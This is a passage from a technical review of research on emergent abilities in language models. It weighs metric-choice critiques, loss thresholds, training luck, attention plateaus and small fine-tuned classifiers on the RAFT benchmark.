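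Their test most relevant to classification used LaMDA. They selected tasks on which its performance jumped under Multiple Choice Grade and scored it again with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is good evidence that the probabilities changed more gradually than the grades, but weaker evidence that the small models were learning the tasks. A model can also improve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, and Wei and colleagues had seen probabilities become less extreme in the same family of models.

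Schaeffer and colleagues also produced jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to classify handwritten characters, and accuracy rose gradually with size. When they counted a success only if the network classified several characters in a row correctly, the same kind of network appeared to acquire the ability suddenly. So a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network, though this does not establish that metrics produced the jumps in language models. In the preprint, they say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also warn about chance findings, since BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, or roughly 88,000 combinations in which someone might notice a jump.

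### The objection from hindsight

Wei, the survey's lead author, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps vanish under other measures but argues that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and giving 37 partial credit does not help them. He considers a smooth measure valuable if it can predict the score people care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. The survey's loss curves had not made such predictions possible.

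He also points out that finer measures do not always remove the jump. When LaMDA had to convert phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss curve bent sharply. On three tasks with written answers, scores that give credit for partly correct text rose at the same model size as exact match. But partial credit does not guarantee a smooth curve. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, one of these scores, ROUGE-L-Sum, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

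The writer Gwern Branwen made a sharper version of the objection in a discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. He argued that accuracy was the natural measure and that people had chosen it before they knew how models would scale. Anyone can explain away a past jump by finding a smoother measure, he said, which is different from predicting the next one. He asked, "without the benefit of hindsight, which reparameterization, exactly...?"

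Another commenter answered that partial credit is a natural idea and predicted that edit distance and the Brier score would continue to show gradual progress on most benchmarks. This claim is testable, but it concerns the shape of future curves under those two measures. A forecaster would also need to know what Brier score corresponds to useful accuracy. Someone later asked what the new measures had successfully predicted in the two and a half years since the paper, and the discussion contains no example.

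Edit distance is more open to the charge of being chosen to fit the result than the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that edit distance missed the ability being tested in word unscrambling. It improved with scale at first and then levelled off, while exact match rose sharply, and the two measures were only weakly related. A model can get closer to the target by putting most of the letters in roughly the right places without finding the word.

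### From the probability of the right label to accuracy

In a follow-up study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) broke the calculation of accuracy into steps and measured how closely each intermediate result followed the amount of computation used in training. They used five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including tests of science, common sense and reading comprehension. In some families, they compared copies of one model saved during training instead of models of different sizes.

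The calculation begins with the log-probability of the correct answer, $\log p(\text{correct})$, where the model could have continued with any text at all. Taking the exponential gives the probability itself. The next step ignores every continuation that is not one of the listed options and calculates the correct answer's share of what remains:

$$s = \frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_{i} p(\text{option}_i)}.$$

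The model's answer is the option with the largest share, and accuracy records only whether that option is correct.

Suppose three models of increasing size read an article written at intermediate level and must classify it as elementary, intermediate or advanced. The probabilities are invented, and the remainder goes to words that are not labels. With three labels, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors in their probability shares.

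| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "intermediate" (correct) | .02 | .06 | .15 |
| Probability of "elementary" | .01 | .03 | .05 |
| Probability of "advanced" | .01 | .11 | .10 |
| Log-probability of the correct label | −3.9 | −2.8 | −1.9 |
| Correct label's share of the three | .50 | .30 | .50 |
| Brier score | .38 | .82 | .39 |
| Answer | right | wrong | right |

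The probability of the correct label rises with each larger model, and someone who saw only the first two models could guess that it would keep rising. Its share of the total probability across the labels falls and then recovers, because the medium model gives even more probability to "advanced". Predicting whether a model will answer correctly therefore also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong labels.

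With three labels, the model is always right if the correct label's share is above one half and always wrong if it is below one third. Between those values, the result depends on how the two wrong labels divide the remainder. If the correct label has .40, the model is right when the others have .30 each and wrong when one of them has .50.

The real data followed this pattern. For each question, the researchers correlated the result of each step with training computation across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation for log-probability was above .75 on about 90% of questions. Taking the exponential keeps the models in the same order, so rank correlations did not change. When the researchers considered only the listed options, only about 40% of questions stayed above .75. Converting shares to Brier scores made almost no difference,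 but converting them to accuracy weakened the correlations again. The same order held in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and ways of summarising the correlations.

This qualifies the 2023 result. The Brier score can turn a jump into a gradual curve, but like accuracy it depends on the wrong options, and on single questions it was not much easier to predict than the shares. In the 2024 study, Schaeffer and colleagues say that continuous measures of this kind are not enough to restore predictability. They also argue that changes in the probabilities of wrong options do not cancel out over many questions, since moving probability from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is competing with the right answer. But their correlations are for individual questions, and a benchmark's average could still be easier to predict than most of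 its questions.

The log-probability of the correct label followed computation best, but it is also the least direct measure of the ability to classify. The study found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rose together as computation increased. Part of this rise may come from learning what kind of answer the prompt calls for. Suppose a small model gives each of the three reading levels a probability of .01, and a large one gives each of them .30. The log-probability of the correct label has risen from −4.6 to −1.2, but its share of the probability given to the three levels is still one third, because the large model has learned to answer with a reading level but not which level is correct.

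### Counting very rare successes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, share the doubts about substitute measures. They point out that a smooth curve for some other quantity does not explain why exact match rises suddenly. Their method, PassUntil, keeps the original definition of success and measures it more finely. A model answers the same question again and again, with some randomness in its choice of words, until it has succeeded $r$ times. If that takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is

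$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}.$$

They set $r$ to 1 or 2 and stopped after about 100,000 attempts if a model kept failing. An ordinary test is far too coarse to detect such low rates.

The estimate for a single question is rough. When $r = 1$ and the true success rate is one in 10,000, the estimate averages about nine times the true rate, because occasional early successes pull the average up. This matters less for comparisons between models, because that ratio changes only slowly with the success rate.

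Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and tested them on writing code, working out dates and naming films from emoji. The emoji task had been cited as emergent. The small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the success rate rose steadily with size. The researchers used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of the largest. Their best forecast, for code, was off by 0.05% of the true value (5.987% against 5.990%). The error was 1.7% for dates and 19% for the emoji films. These results support the idea that a score that stays flat at zero can hide predictable progress, though the largest model was small even for 2023.

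Finer measurement did not make every task predictable. Hu and colleagues also used eight tasks in which a model had to pick up deliberately unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. On five of them, performance improved faster with size than their scaling formula allows, so a forecast based on the formula would have been too low. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded within the limit. The researchers proved that, under their formula, growth should slow on a task with several necessary steps, the opposite of what they saw. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A formula with two such mechanisms fitted the data well, but they acknowledge that this is only a superficial test of the idea.

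PassUntil is much less useful for labels. Hu and colleagues designed it for tasks on which random guessing never succeeds, and even in the emoji film task they had to remove titles that are common words, such as "it". With labels, lucky guesses can hide a small improvement. Repeated sampling also adds little information when the answer is a single token, because it only estimates the probability the model gives that token, which a tester with access to the model's probabilities can read directly. Sampling is more informative for written answers because many different answers may be correct, such as different programs that do the same job.

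### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

The studies so far look for progress that is too small for a score to register. Wu and Lo looked for larger changes that cancel each other out. They tested 56 open models on multiple-choice tasks with known jumps, including the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam. Their measure is based on $s$, the correct answer's share of the listed options:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}(1-s_t)^2,$$

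where $K$ is the number of questions and higher is better. They sorted the questions into groups by how well the models below the jump had done on them, and plotted each group separately.

On the easiest questions, performance rose with training computation, then fell, then rose again. On the hardest questions, it fell first and rose later. Before the jump, these opposite trends roughly cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. The jump began at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began to rise again, which on MMLU was about $3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in six tasks, but not in three tasks without a jump.

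This hidden change differs from the one Schaeffer and colleagues proposed. The average still rose sharply on MMLU and arithmetic, even though the measure is continuous. Of the three main tasks, only the third, a set of questions in Persian, had a smooth curve. On MMLU, the researchers also had to split the questions into groups to see what was happening below the threshold.

Their explanation for the hard questions is that models first learn a shortcut that gives the wrong answer. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an answer that would be right without "doesn't" a higher probability than the correct one. The alarming words in some of RAFT's impact statements may mislead models in a similar way.

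Some of the pattern may come from the method, however. Wu and Lo sorted the questions using the small models' results, then plotted those same results. Even if those models had been guessing, the "easy" group would contain the questions they happened to get right, and larger models with different answering patterns would do worse on them. Larger models would do better on the "hard" group for the same reason. A cleaner test would sort the questions with one set of models and plot the results of another.

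The printed example questions suggest another explanation. The table compares three sizes of Pythia, all trained on the same text, on two of these questions.

| Question and answer | 70 million | 160 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from cacao seeds: chocolate (correct) | .37 | .71 | .32 |
| Found in all fresh impact craters: ejecta and raised rims (correct) | .17 | .02 | .14 |
| Found in all fresh impact craters: ejecta (incomplete, so wrong) | .48 | .82 | .36 |

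The first question is from the easiest group and the second from the hardest. The billion-parameter model scores lower than the 160-million-parameter model on the chocolate question and higher on the craters question, but in both cases it is just less confident in its answer. Across all twelve examples from these two groups, the 160-million-parameter model gives its top option a probability of .43 to .82, while the billion-parameter model gives its top option .28 to .37, close to the .25 of an even split. A general loss of confidence lowers the score on questions the smaller model got right and raises it on questions the smaller model got wrong, without any change in knowledge.

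Twelve examples chosen to illustrate a pattern cannot show how much of it has this cause. Wu and Lo also found that accuracy on the easiest group of questions rose, fell and rose again. Lower confidence alone would not produce that, because it doesn't change which option the model ranks highest, but the way they sorted the questions might.

### A measure that ignores confidence

For two labels, the AUC avoids the problem that affects the loss and the Brier score, because it depends only on how the model ranks the texts. If a larger model halves the difference in log-probability between the labels on every text, its loss changes but its AUC stays the same. With three labels, a tester can calculate the AUC for each pair of labels.

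On toxic comments, the smaller Gopher models did no better than guessing even by this measure. The three multiple-choice tasks in the 2022 survey gave a similar result, with right and wrong answers separating only when accuracy rose. Both results come from a few model families and short texts, but they suggest that finer measures have uncovered less progress in choosing between labels than in arithmetic. Comparing the rankings across model sizes would show whether the same holds for long documents.

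## Training models under controlled conditions to look for thresholds

Most of the results so far come from models that different organisations trained on different text and tested with different prompts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. On the high-school questions in RACE, a set of reading questions from school English exams, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, Gopher 71.6% and Chinchilla 82.3%, although Chinchilla is the smallest of the three. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), GPT-3 was tested with a different prompt format, so its score is not comparable with the other two. The format also changes the apparent effect of size. In *Scaling Language Models*, changing the format on RACE raised the smaller models' accuracy and lowered Gopher's.

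Researchers who train their own models can keep the text, the tokenizer and the design fixed, and vary only the number of parameters and the amount of training. They can also save copies during training and compare a small model late in training with a large one early in training when both have the same pretraining loss, meaning that they predict text equally well. Public models rarely allow this comparison because the loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer, which usually differ between models.

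Small models are harder to tune, so training every model on the same text does not guarantee a fair comparison. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters, trying many settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters. With 4 settings per model size, they could not see the usual regular fall in loss as models grow, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. At 4 million parameters, about 8% of random settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. A small model may therefore fail only because its settings were unsuitable.

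### Performance plotted against loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct search for a threshold. The researchers trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three long runs, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, used 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the researchers tested a saved copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 runs had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and used 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each shorter run had its own learning-rate schedule, because a model stopped partway through a longer schedule has not reached the lowest loss possible with that many tokens.

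They tested the models on twelve datasets, six in each language, and plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. The table gives eight of the twelve. A correlation of −1 would mean that performance rises in a straight line as the loss falls, and a flat stretch weakens the correlation.

| Test | Task | Correlation with loss | When performance improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answering factual questions | −.994 | From the start |
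| HellaSwag | Choosing what happens next | −.994 | From the start |
| RACE | Questions about an English passage | −.963 | From the start |
| C3 | Questions about a Chinese passage | −.993 | From the start |
| MMLU | Exam questions, English | −.903 | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions, Chinese | −.884 | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | −.874 | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
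| GSM8K-Chinese | The same problems, translated | −.829 | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

When Du and colleagues plotted performance against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve on most tests, so a small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly performed about equally well if their losses were equal. When they plotted performance against computation instead, models of different sizes followed different curves on most tests.

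On the last four tests, the models stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token ($e^{-2.2} \approx .11$). As the loss fell further, performance rose gradually rather than jumping. Size alone did not determine which models improved beyond guessing. Models with 6 billion parameters trained on up to 250 billion tokens stayed near guessing, while the one trained on 3 trillion tokens reached a loss of about 2.0.

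Plotting scores against loss also reduces the tuning problem. A badly tuned model has a higher loss than it should, but its point on the graph can still fall on the same curve as those of well-tuned models.

Du and colleagues checked the general pattern on two public model families. They read LLaMA's losses and scores off published graphs and found that models with 7 to 65 billion parameters mostly followed the same curve of score against loss, except for the largest one early in training. Pythia's models also shared a curve. They could not confirm the threshold with either family, because no Pythia model beats guessing on MMLU and LLaMA's developers had not released earlier training checkpoints. The threshold of 2.2 therefore comes from a single set of models, although three BIG-Bench tasks showed a similar bend in that set.

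### Defining emergence by loss

From these results, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Wei and colleagues had used the same wording for smaller and larger models. If $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ the threshold and guessing counts as zero, performance is

$$\text{performance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

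where $f$ rises as the loss falls. The older definition follows as a special case. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with $N$ parameters is roughly

$$L(N) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large the model is. The loss reaches $\eta$ at the size

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha},$$

and on a graph against size the ability appears there.

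The threshold size depends on how much text the model was trained on, not only on the task. With invented values of $\eta = 2.2$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $L_\infty = 1.8$, for example, if more training text lowers $L_\infty$ to 1.7, the threshold size falls by almost half. This may be why a recent model with a few billion parameters can do things that once took a hundred billion.

The loss threshold does not transfer between model families either, because a loss of 2.2 is not comparable across different tokenizers and collections of text. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on a shared public text and correcting for vocabulary size. Without such a correction, nobody can use their figure to tell whether another model has passed the threshold.

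### Reading questions and exam questions

RACE and MMLU both consist of exam questions, and Du and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt for both. On RACE, the model also has to read an article, but performance improved from the start. The same happened on C3, the Chinese reading test, so having to read a text does not by itself keep small models at chance.

Du and colleagues think the difference comes from difficulty, because MMLU requires broad knowledge at high-school, college or professional level. Also, the evidence needed to answer a RACE question is in the article, while for MMLU the model must have learned it during training. Document classification resembles RACE in that the text to be classified is in the prompt. But a classifier with fifty labels may have to work out from examples what separates the classes. RACE doesn't test this ability, because each question states exactly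 what to look for.

Some of the improvement on RACE may come from ruling out implausible options, which a model can do without reading the article. *Scaling Language Models* raises this possibility for a fine-tuned system with only 223 million parameters, which scored 90.5% on RACE, far above Gopher. Testing Du and colleagues' small models with the articles removed would show how much of their improvement depended on the text. The articles also usually run to only a few hundred words, so RACE results are weak evidence about documents of several thousand.

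The question format may matter too. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two ways of asking a multiple-choice question. In the "cloze" form, the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the answers themselves, and in the other form the model sees a lettered list and picks a letter. Smaller models need the cloze form, while larger ones can use the letters. A model that has not learned to connect letters with options will guess on MMLU's lettered questions even if it knows the answers. Du and colleagues do not specify which form they used for RACE, so a difference in format could partly explain the contrast between the two tests. Format cannot explain the bend on the maths problems, because the model writes out its own solutions to those.

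### Does the Brier score answer the critics?

Du and colleagues re-scored the saved copies on MMLU and C-Eval to test the argument that accuracy hides gradual progress. They used the average probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which here is the sum of the squared errors on the four options, averaged over all questions. The curve for the probability of the correct option bent at the same loss as the accuracy curve. The Brier score improved earlier, which looks like the hidden progress that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

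Du and colleagues reply that this early improvement is not progress on the task, because a model can lower its Brier score just by becoming less confident. A model that ignores the question and gives each of the four options a probability of .25 scores .75. Because the correct answers in both tests are spread evenly over the four letters, a model can score below .75 only by using the question, and the models did so only after the loss had passed the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that the same is true of the LaMDA results, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They calculate that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing, but this depends on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score.

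The reply is right about what a falling Brier score doesn't prove. It is less convincing as evidence that the small models had learned nothing, because a model can know something about the answers and still score worse than .75. The table compares four invented models. The last two have the same knowledge, which doubles the correct option's weight on every question before the four probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

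| Model | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | .25 | 1.50 |
| .25 for every option | 25% | .25 | .75 |
| Starts from .97 for A and .01 for each other option, then doubles the correct one | 25% | .26 | 1.41 |
| Starts from .25 for every option, then doubles the correct one | 100% | .40 | .48 |

The third model always answers A, and it scores near chance or worse on all three measures. A strong preference for one letter can therefore keep a model's knowledge from showing up in continuous measures as well as in accuracy. To rule this out, Du and colleagues would have to remove each model's average preference for each letter, or check whether a letter gets more probability on the questions where it is correct than on the others.

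Their experiment rules out the simpler explanation that choosing the most probable option created the floor on its own. If the small models had known something and had no strong preference among the letters, the average probability of the correct option would have risen above .25. There are also signs that very small models contain usable information. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with 25 training datasets in which probability-based measures made MMLU results over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the final computation.

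### Equal loss does not always mean equal behaviour

Later work supports the link between loss and performance on ordinary benchmarks. Lourie and colleagues cite a study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models with the same training data and the same loss had the same capabilities, even when their designs and tokenizers differed. Results on less typical tests are more complicated.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), Wen, Wu and colleagues tested saved copies of OLMo3 and Apertus, two model families whose developers release all their data. In one test, they took eight standard sentiment and topic classification datasets and swapped the labels in the prompt, so that a positive film review, for example, was labelled "negative". To do well, a model has to follow the examples instead of what it already associates with the words. Accuracy was stable throughout training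 with the normal labels, but with swapped labels it swung abruptly between neighbouring copies while the loss hardly changed.

The swings could be very large. In a related test, the examples were sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, but the answer to the next sum was not 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues saw similar swings when they measured the difference in probability between the right and wrong answers, so measuring accuracy did not cause them. Averaging the weights of five saved copies of the model reduced the swings but did not remove them.

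Size still made a difference. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, small models consistently kept to the usual meaning of the labels, while large ones often followed the examples. Few-label classification requires a similar ability when a class has an unusual definition. The label "positive" already means something to a model before it sees any examples, but "include in the review" depends on criteria chosen for that review. On classes like the second, models with equal loss could differ in performance much more than Du and colleagues' curves suggest.

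A shared threshold for several abilities may also be unusual. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports that different points of grammar improved at different times in training while the overall loss fell smoothly. The timing also differed on a continuous measure, the difference in log-probability between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The average loss over all text therefore cannot show when a model begins to learn a particular ability.

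### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Du and colleagues trained each combination of size and data once. If luck decides whether a run succeeds, one run per size can give a false picture of the effect of size. Suppose a share $q$ of runs succeed with an average accuracy $s$ and the rest fail with an average accuracy $f$. The average over all runs is

$$\bar{a} = q\,s + (1-q)\,f.$$

The table shows an invented two-class task with $s = .90$ and $f = .50$, on which larger models succeed more often.

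| Model | Runs that succeed | Average of many runs | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | .54 | .50 |
| Second | 30% | .62 | .50 |
| Third | 50% | .70 | .50 or .90 |
| Fourth | 70% | .78 | .90 |
| Largest | 90% | .86 | .90 |

The average rises steadily, but no single run scores near .70. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump from .50 to .90. The jump could come between any two neighbouring sizes, and it might come somewhere else on a second attempt.

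In the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the most common accuracy across runs rose sharply at a certain network size, while the average rose more gradually. Success was possible only in networks with at least three layers, and it became gradually more likely as size increased.

An average can also jump if the share of successful runs changes quickly. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using sentences most of which fitted two different rules. When 10% of the training sentences favoured the correct rule, average accuracy on new sentences rose from almost zero to about 80%. Some individual runs scored 80 to 100%, while others scored zero. The change in training data had made the models more likely to learn the correct rule, although their size stayed the same.

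Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiment shows how data and model size can substitute for each other. They retrained the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around the guessing level or better. All runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level at 10%. But the larger model was given five passes through the data and the smaller one two, so size was not the only difference. The loss on ordinary text formed a single smooth cluster across the 80 runs, so it would not have shown which copies had failed.

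The effect of luck on full-size models is less clear. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was the same and only the starting weights changed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs with 3 billion parameters averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of tests. These results are compatible, because gains and losses on single tests can cancel out in an average, and three runs are too few to reveal an occasional failure. Luck probably doesn't explain Du and colleagues' threshold, since their three long runs began to improve at about the same loss, but it could plausibly explain a single surprising score on one classification task.

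### Why longer inputs might delay learning

Text length could matter during training if a model has to discover which few tokens are relevant. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors, each with $d$ numbers, and the correct output is the last vector multiplied by a fixed matrix. The model has to learn both which vector to use and what the matrix is.

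At the start it gives every position the same attention, $1/T$, so the relevant vector makes up only a small part of what it processes. Let $w$ measure how far the model has learned the matrix, and $\Delta a$ how much higher the relevant position scores than the others. Both begin at zero, and early in training they change at the rates

$$\dot{w} \approx \frac{1+\Delta a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \dot{\Delta a} \approx \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}.$$

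Attention cannot improve until $w$ has grown a little, because attending to the right position only helps once the model can use the information there. After that, growth in $w$ and improvement in attention speed each other up. The loss barely changes for a long time and then drops steeply. The length of this plateau is proportional to $T\sqrt{d}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so doubling the input length roughly doubles the time needed to learn.

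If the relevant vector appears $B$ times in the sequence, it receives $B$ times as much attention at the start, and the plateau shrinks by about the same factor. Repeating one particular vector across many training sequences also shortens the plateau. The model quickly learns what to do with the repeated vector, which increases its attention to the right position and speeds up learning for all the other vectors.

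Zucchet and colleagues then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, on two tasks. One was a more realistic version of the earlier task. In the other, the model receives pairs of symbols and must output the partner of a given symbol.

| Setting | Fitted length of the plateau | Effect of doubling the input |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model | $1.51\,T^{0.99}B^{-0.99}d^{0.49}$ | 2.0 times as long |
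| Two-layer Transformer | $0.76\,T^{0.80}B^{-0.80}d^{1.29}$ | 1.7 times as long |
| Recalling pairs ($P$ pairs, $V$ different symbols) | $0.55\,P^{2.25}V^{0.79}$ | 4.8 times as long |

Recalling pairs may be so sensitive to length because the model has to learn two attention patterns together. On this task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences made it up to twice as fast. Too much repetition led some models to learn a shortcut, such as answering with the most frequent symbol, which failed on sequences without repetition.

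Other experiments confirm that attention is the obstacle. Baherwani and colleagues trained models to predict how rows of coloured cells change under a rule that looks only at neighbouring cells. With rows of 512 cells, the models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed attention towards the relevant cells, the period without progress shrank to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. Using more rules or more complex ones mostly didn't change how long this period lasted.

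Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that attention was already shifting towards the right positions while the loss was still nearly flat. This hidden progress differs from the kind Schaeffer and colleagues proposed, because a finer score for the model's answers might miss it. The change is inside the network and has hardly affected the answers yet.

Ordinary text gives a less simple result. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. For batches of $S$ sequences with $C$ tokens each, these heads form after about

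$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{S^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates to the weights. Doubling the length of the sequences cuts the number of updates by 35%, but raises the number of tokens the model has to read by 30%. Whether longer inputs delay learning thus depends on whether one counts updates or tokens. Text with more repeated word pairs produced stronger heads, but not significantly earlier ones, in contrast to the artificial tasks. The formula held for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and size made no significant difference.

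### From training time to model size

The plateaus in these experiments all occur over training time in a model of fixed size, whereas Wei and colleagues' definition applies to finished models of different sizes within a family. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that sudden changes during training are well documented. Some abilities also fade as training continues, so a longer run is not always better.

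An ability that models learn suddenly during training can still seem to require a certain model size. Suppose an ability appears after 200,000 steps in a model with 1 billion parameters, after 100,000 steps with 2 billion and after 50,000 with 4 billion. If training stops at 80,000 steps, only the largest model has the ability, but at 250,000 steps all three do. Baherwani and colleagues' larger models did learn earlier on average. Zucchet and colleagues point out that many graphs of emergence plot performance against total computation, which grows with both model size and training time, so the graphs cannot separate the effects of the two.

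Abrupt learning can also produce a smooth curve. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model learned different examples of the same copying task at different training steps. The average score over hundreds of such examples would rise gradually even if the model learned each one suddenly. A gradual curve on a large classification test therefore doesn't rule out abrupt learning of individual examples.

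These results are hard to apply to document classification, mainly because the small Transformers were learning their task from scratch. A prompted language model has already learned attention patterns from other text before it is given the document. Induction heads, for example, form within roughly the first 3 billion tokens of training, and even the shortest of Du and colleagues' runs used 33 billion. A lack of induction heads is therefore unlikely to be why a fully trained small model fails to classify documents. The model may lack some rarer pattern, such as one that links a criterion in the instructions to a single distant sentence, but nobody has identified one.

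On RAFT, GPT-2 beat the guessing limit on impact statements, where one sentence can decide the label, but fell below it on reading level, where clues run through the whole text. If finding sparse evidence were the main obstacle for small models, GPT-2 should have had more trouble with impact statements than with reading level. Truncated documents and label bias affected both results, so they do not refute this explanation. A cleaner test could use OLMo3, whose developers have released checkpoints from throughout its training. Researchers could give those checkpoints documents of equal length in which the decisive sentence appears once, twice or four times, and see whether repetition helps the smaller model more than the larger one.

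## Fine-tuning, calibration and answer format: getting more from the same model

If a small model scores near chance only because of how testers question it, they should be able to raise its score without making it larger. RAFT allows a test of this because several groups trained models much smaller than GPT-3 on each task's fifty labeled examples, instead of putting the examples in a prompt.

### Training on RAFT's fifty labels

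The best known of these systems is T-Few, the first to pass the crowd workers' average. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, which introduced it, gives these macro-F1 scores:

| System | Parameters | Impact statements | OneStopEnglish | Review inclusion | AI safety research | Average of 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few | 11B | .833 | .676 | .508 | .736 | .758 |
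| PET | 235M | .857 | .646 | .493 | .638 | .696 |
| SetFit | 110M | .872 | .521 | .493 | .628 | .669 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 175B | .679 | .431 | .516 | .656 | .627 |

PET's scores on the first two tasks are identical to the crowd workers'. PET's reported average is correct only with these figures, so the match is probably not a copying error.

All three fine-tuned systems (SetFit, PET and T-Few) beat GPT-3 on impact statements and OneStopEnglish, although SetFit has about 1,600 times fewer parameters. On the safety task, the two small systems, SetFit and PET, scored slightly below GPT-3, and T-Few scored .08 above it. On the review task, SetFit and PET got exactly the score they would have got by rejecting every paper, and T-Few did little better. The training set for that task included only one accepted paper, so the systems had almost nothing to learn from.

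T-Few starts from T0, a model already trained further on many labelled datasets rewritten as prompts and answers. T-Few keeps T0's weights fixed and learns multipliers for some of the numbers the model computes in each layer. There are about a million multipliers, equal to 0.01% of the model's size, and each starts at 1, so the model is unchanged at first. Training takes 1,000 steps of eight examples, so each of the fifty labelled texts is used about 160 times. The whole process takes half an hour on one graphics processor.

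The training objective matters too. Besides raising the probability of the right label, T-Few raises it relative to the wrong ones. If $\beta(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of label $y$, one part of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\beta(\text{right label})}}{\sum_{y} e^{\beta(y)}}.$$

One part of T-Few's training loss uses the same comparison between labels that determines the answer in classification. Another part directly penalises probability on wrong labels. Without these two parts, T-Few's average accuracy on a set of other benchmarks fell from 72.4% to 68.3%.

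SetFit, introduced in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues, 2022), needs no prompt and no names for the classes. It uses a sentence transformer, a small network that turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector, with similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. SetFit first pairs up the labelled texts and adjusts the network to move vectors closer together for texts of the same class and further apart for texts of different classes. Fifty texts can form $50 \times 49 / 2 = 1{,}225$ pairs, so the network has many more comparisons to learn from than labels. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then learns to predict the class from the vectors. The review task has no pair of accepted papers to learn from, which may be why SetFit classified none as accepted.

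The fine-tuning method also makes a large difference. On five other datasets with eight examples per class, SetFit averaged 62.3, while ordinary fine-tuning of a model three times its size averaged 43.0. On RAFT, SetFit averaged .713 with 355 million parameters and .669 with 110 million. Size therefore still helps, but there is no sign that small models must perform at chance.

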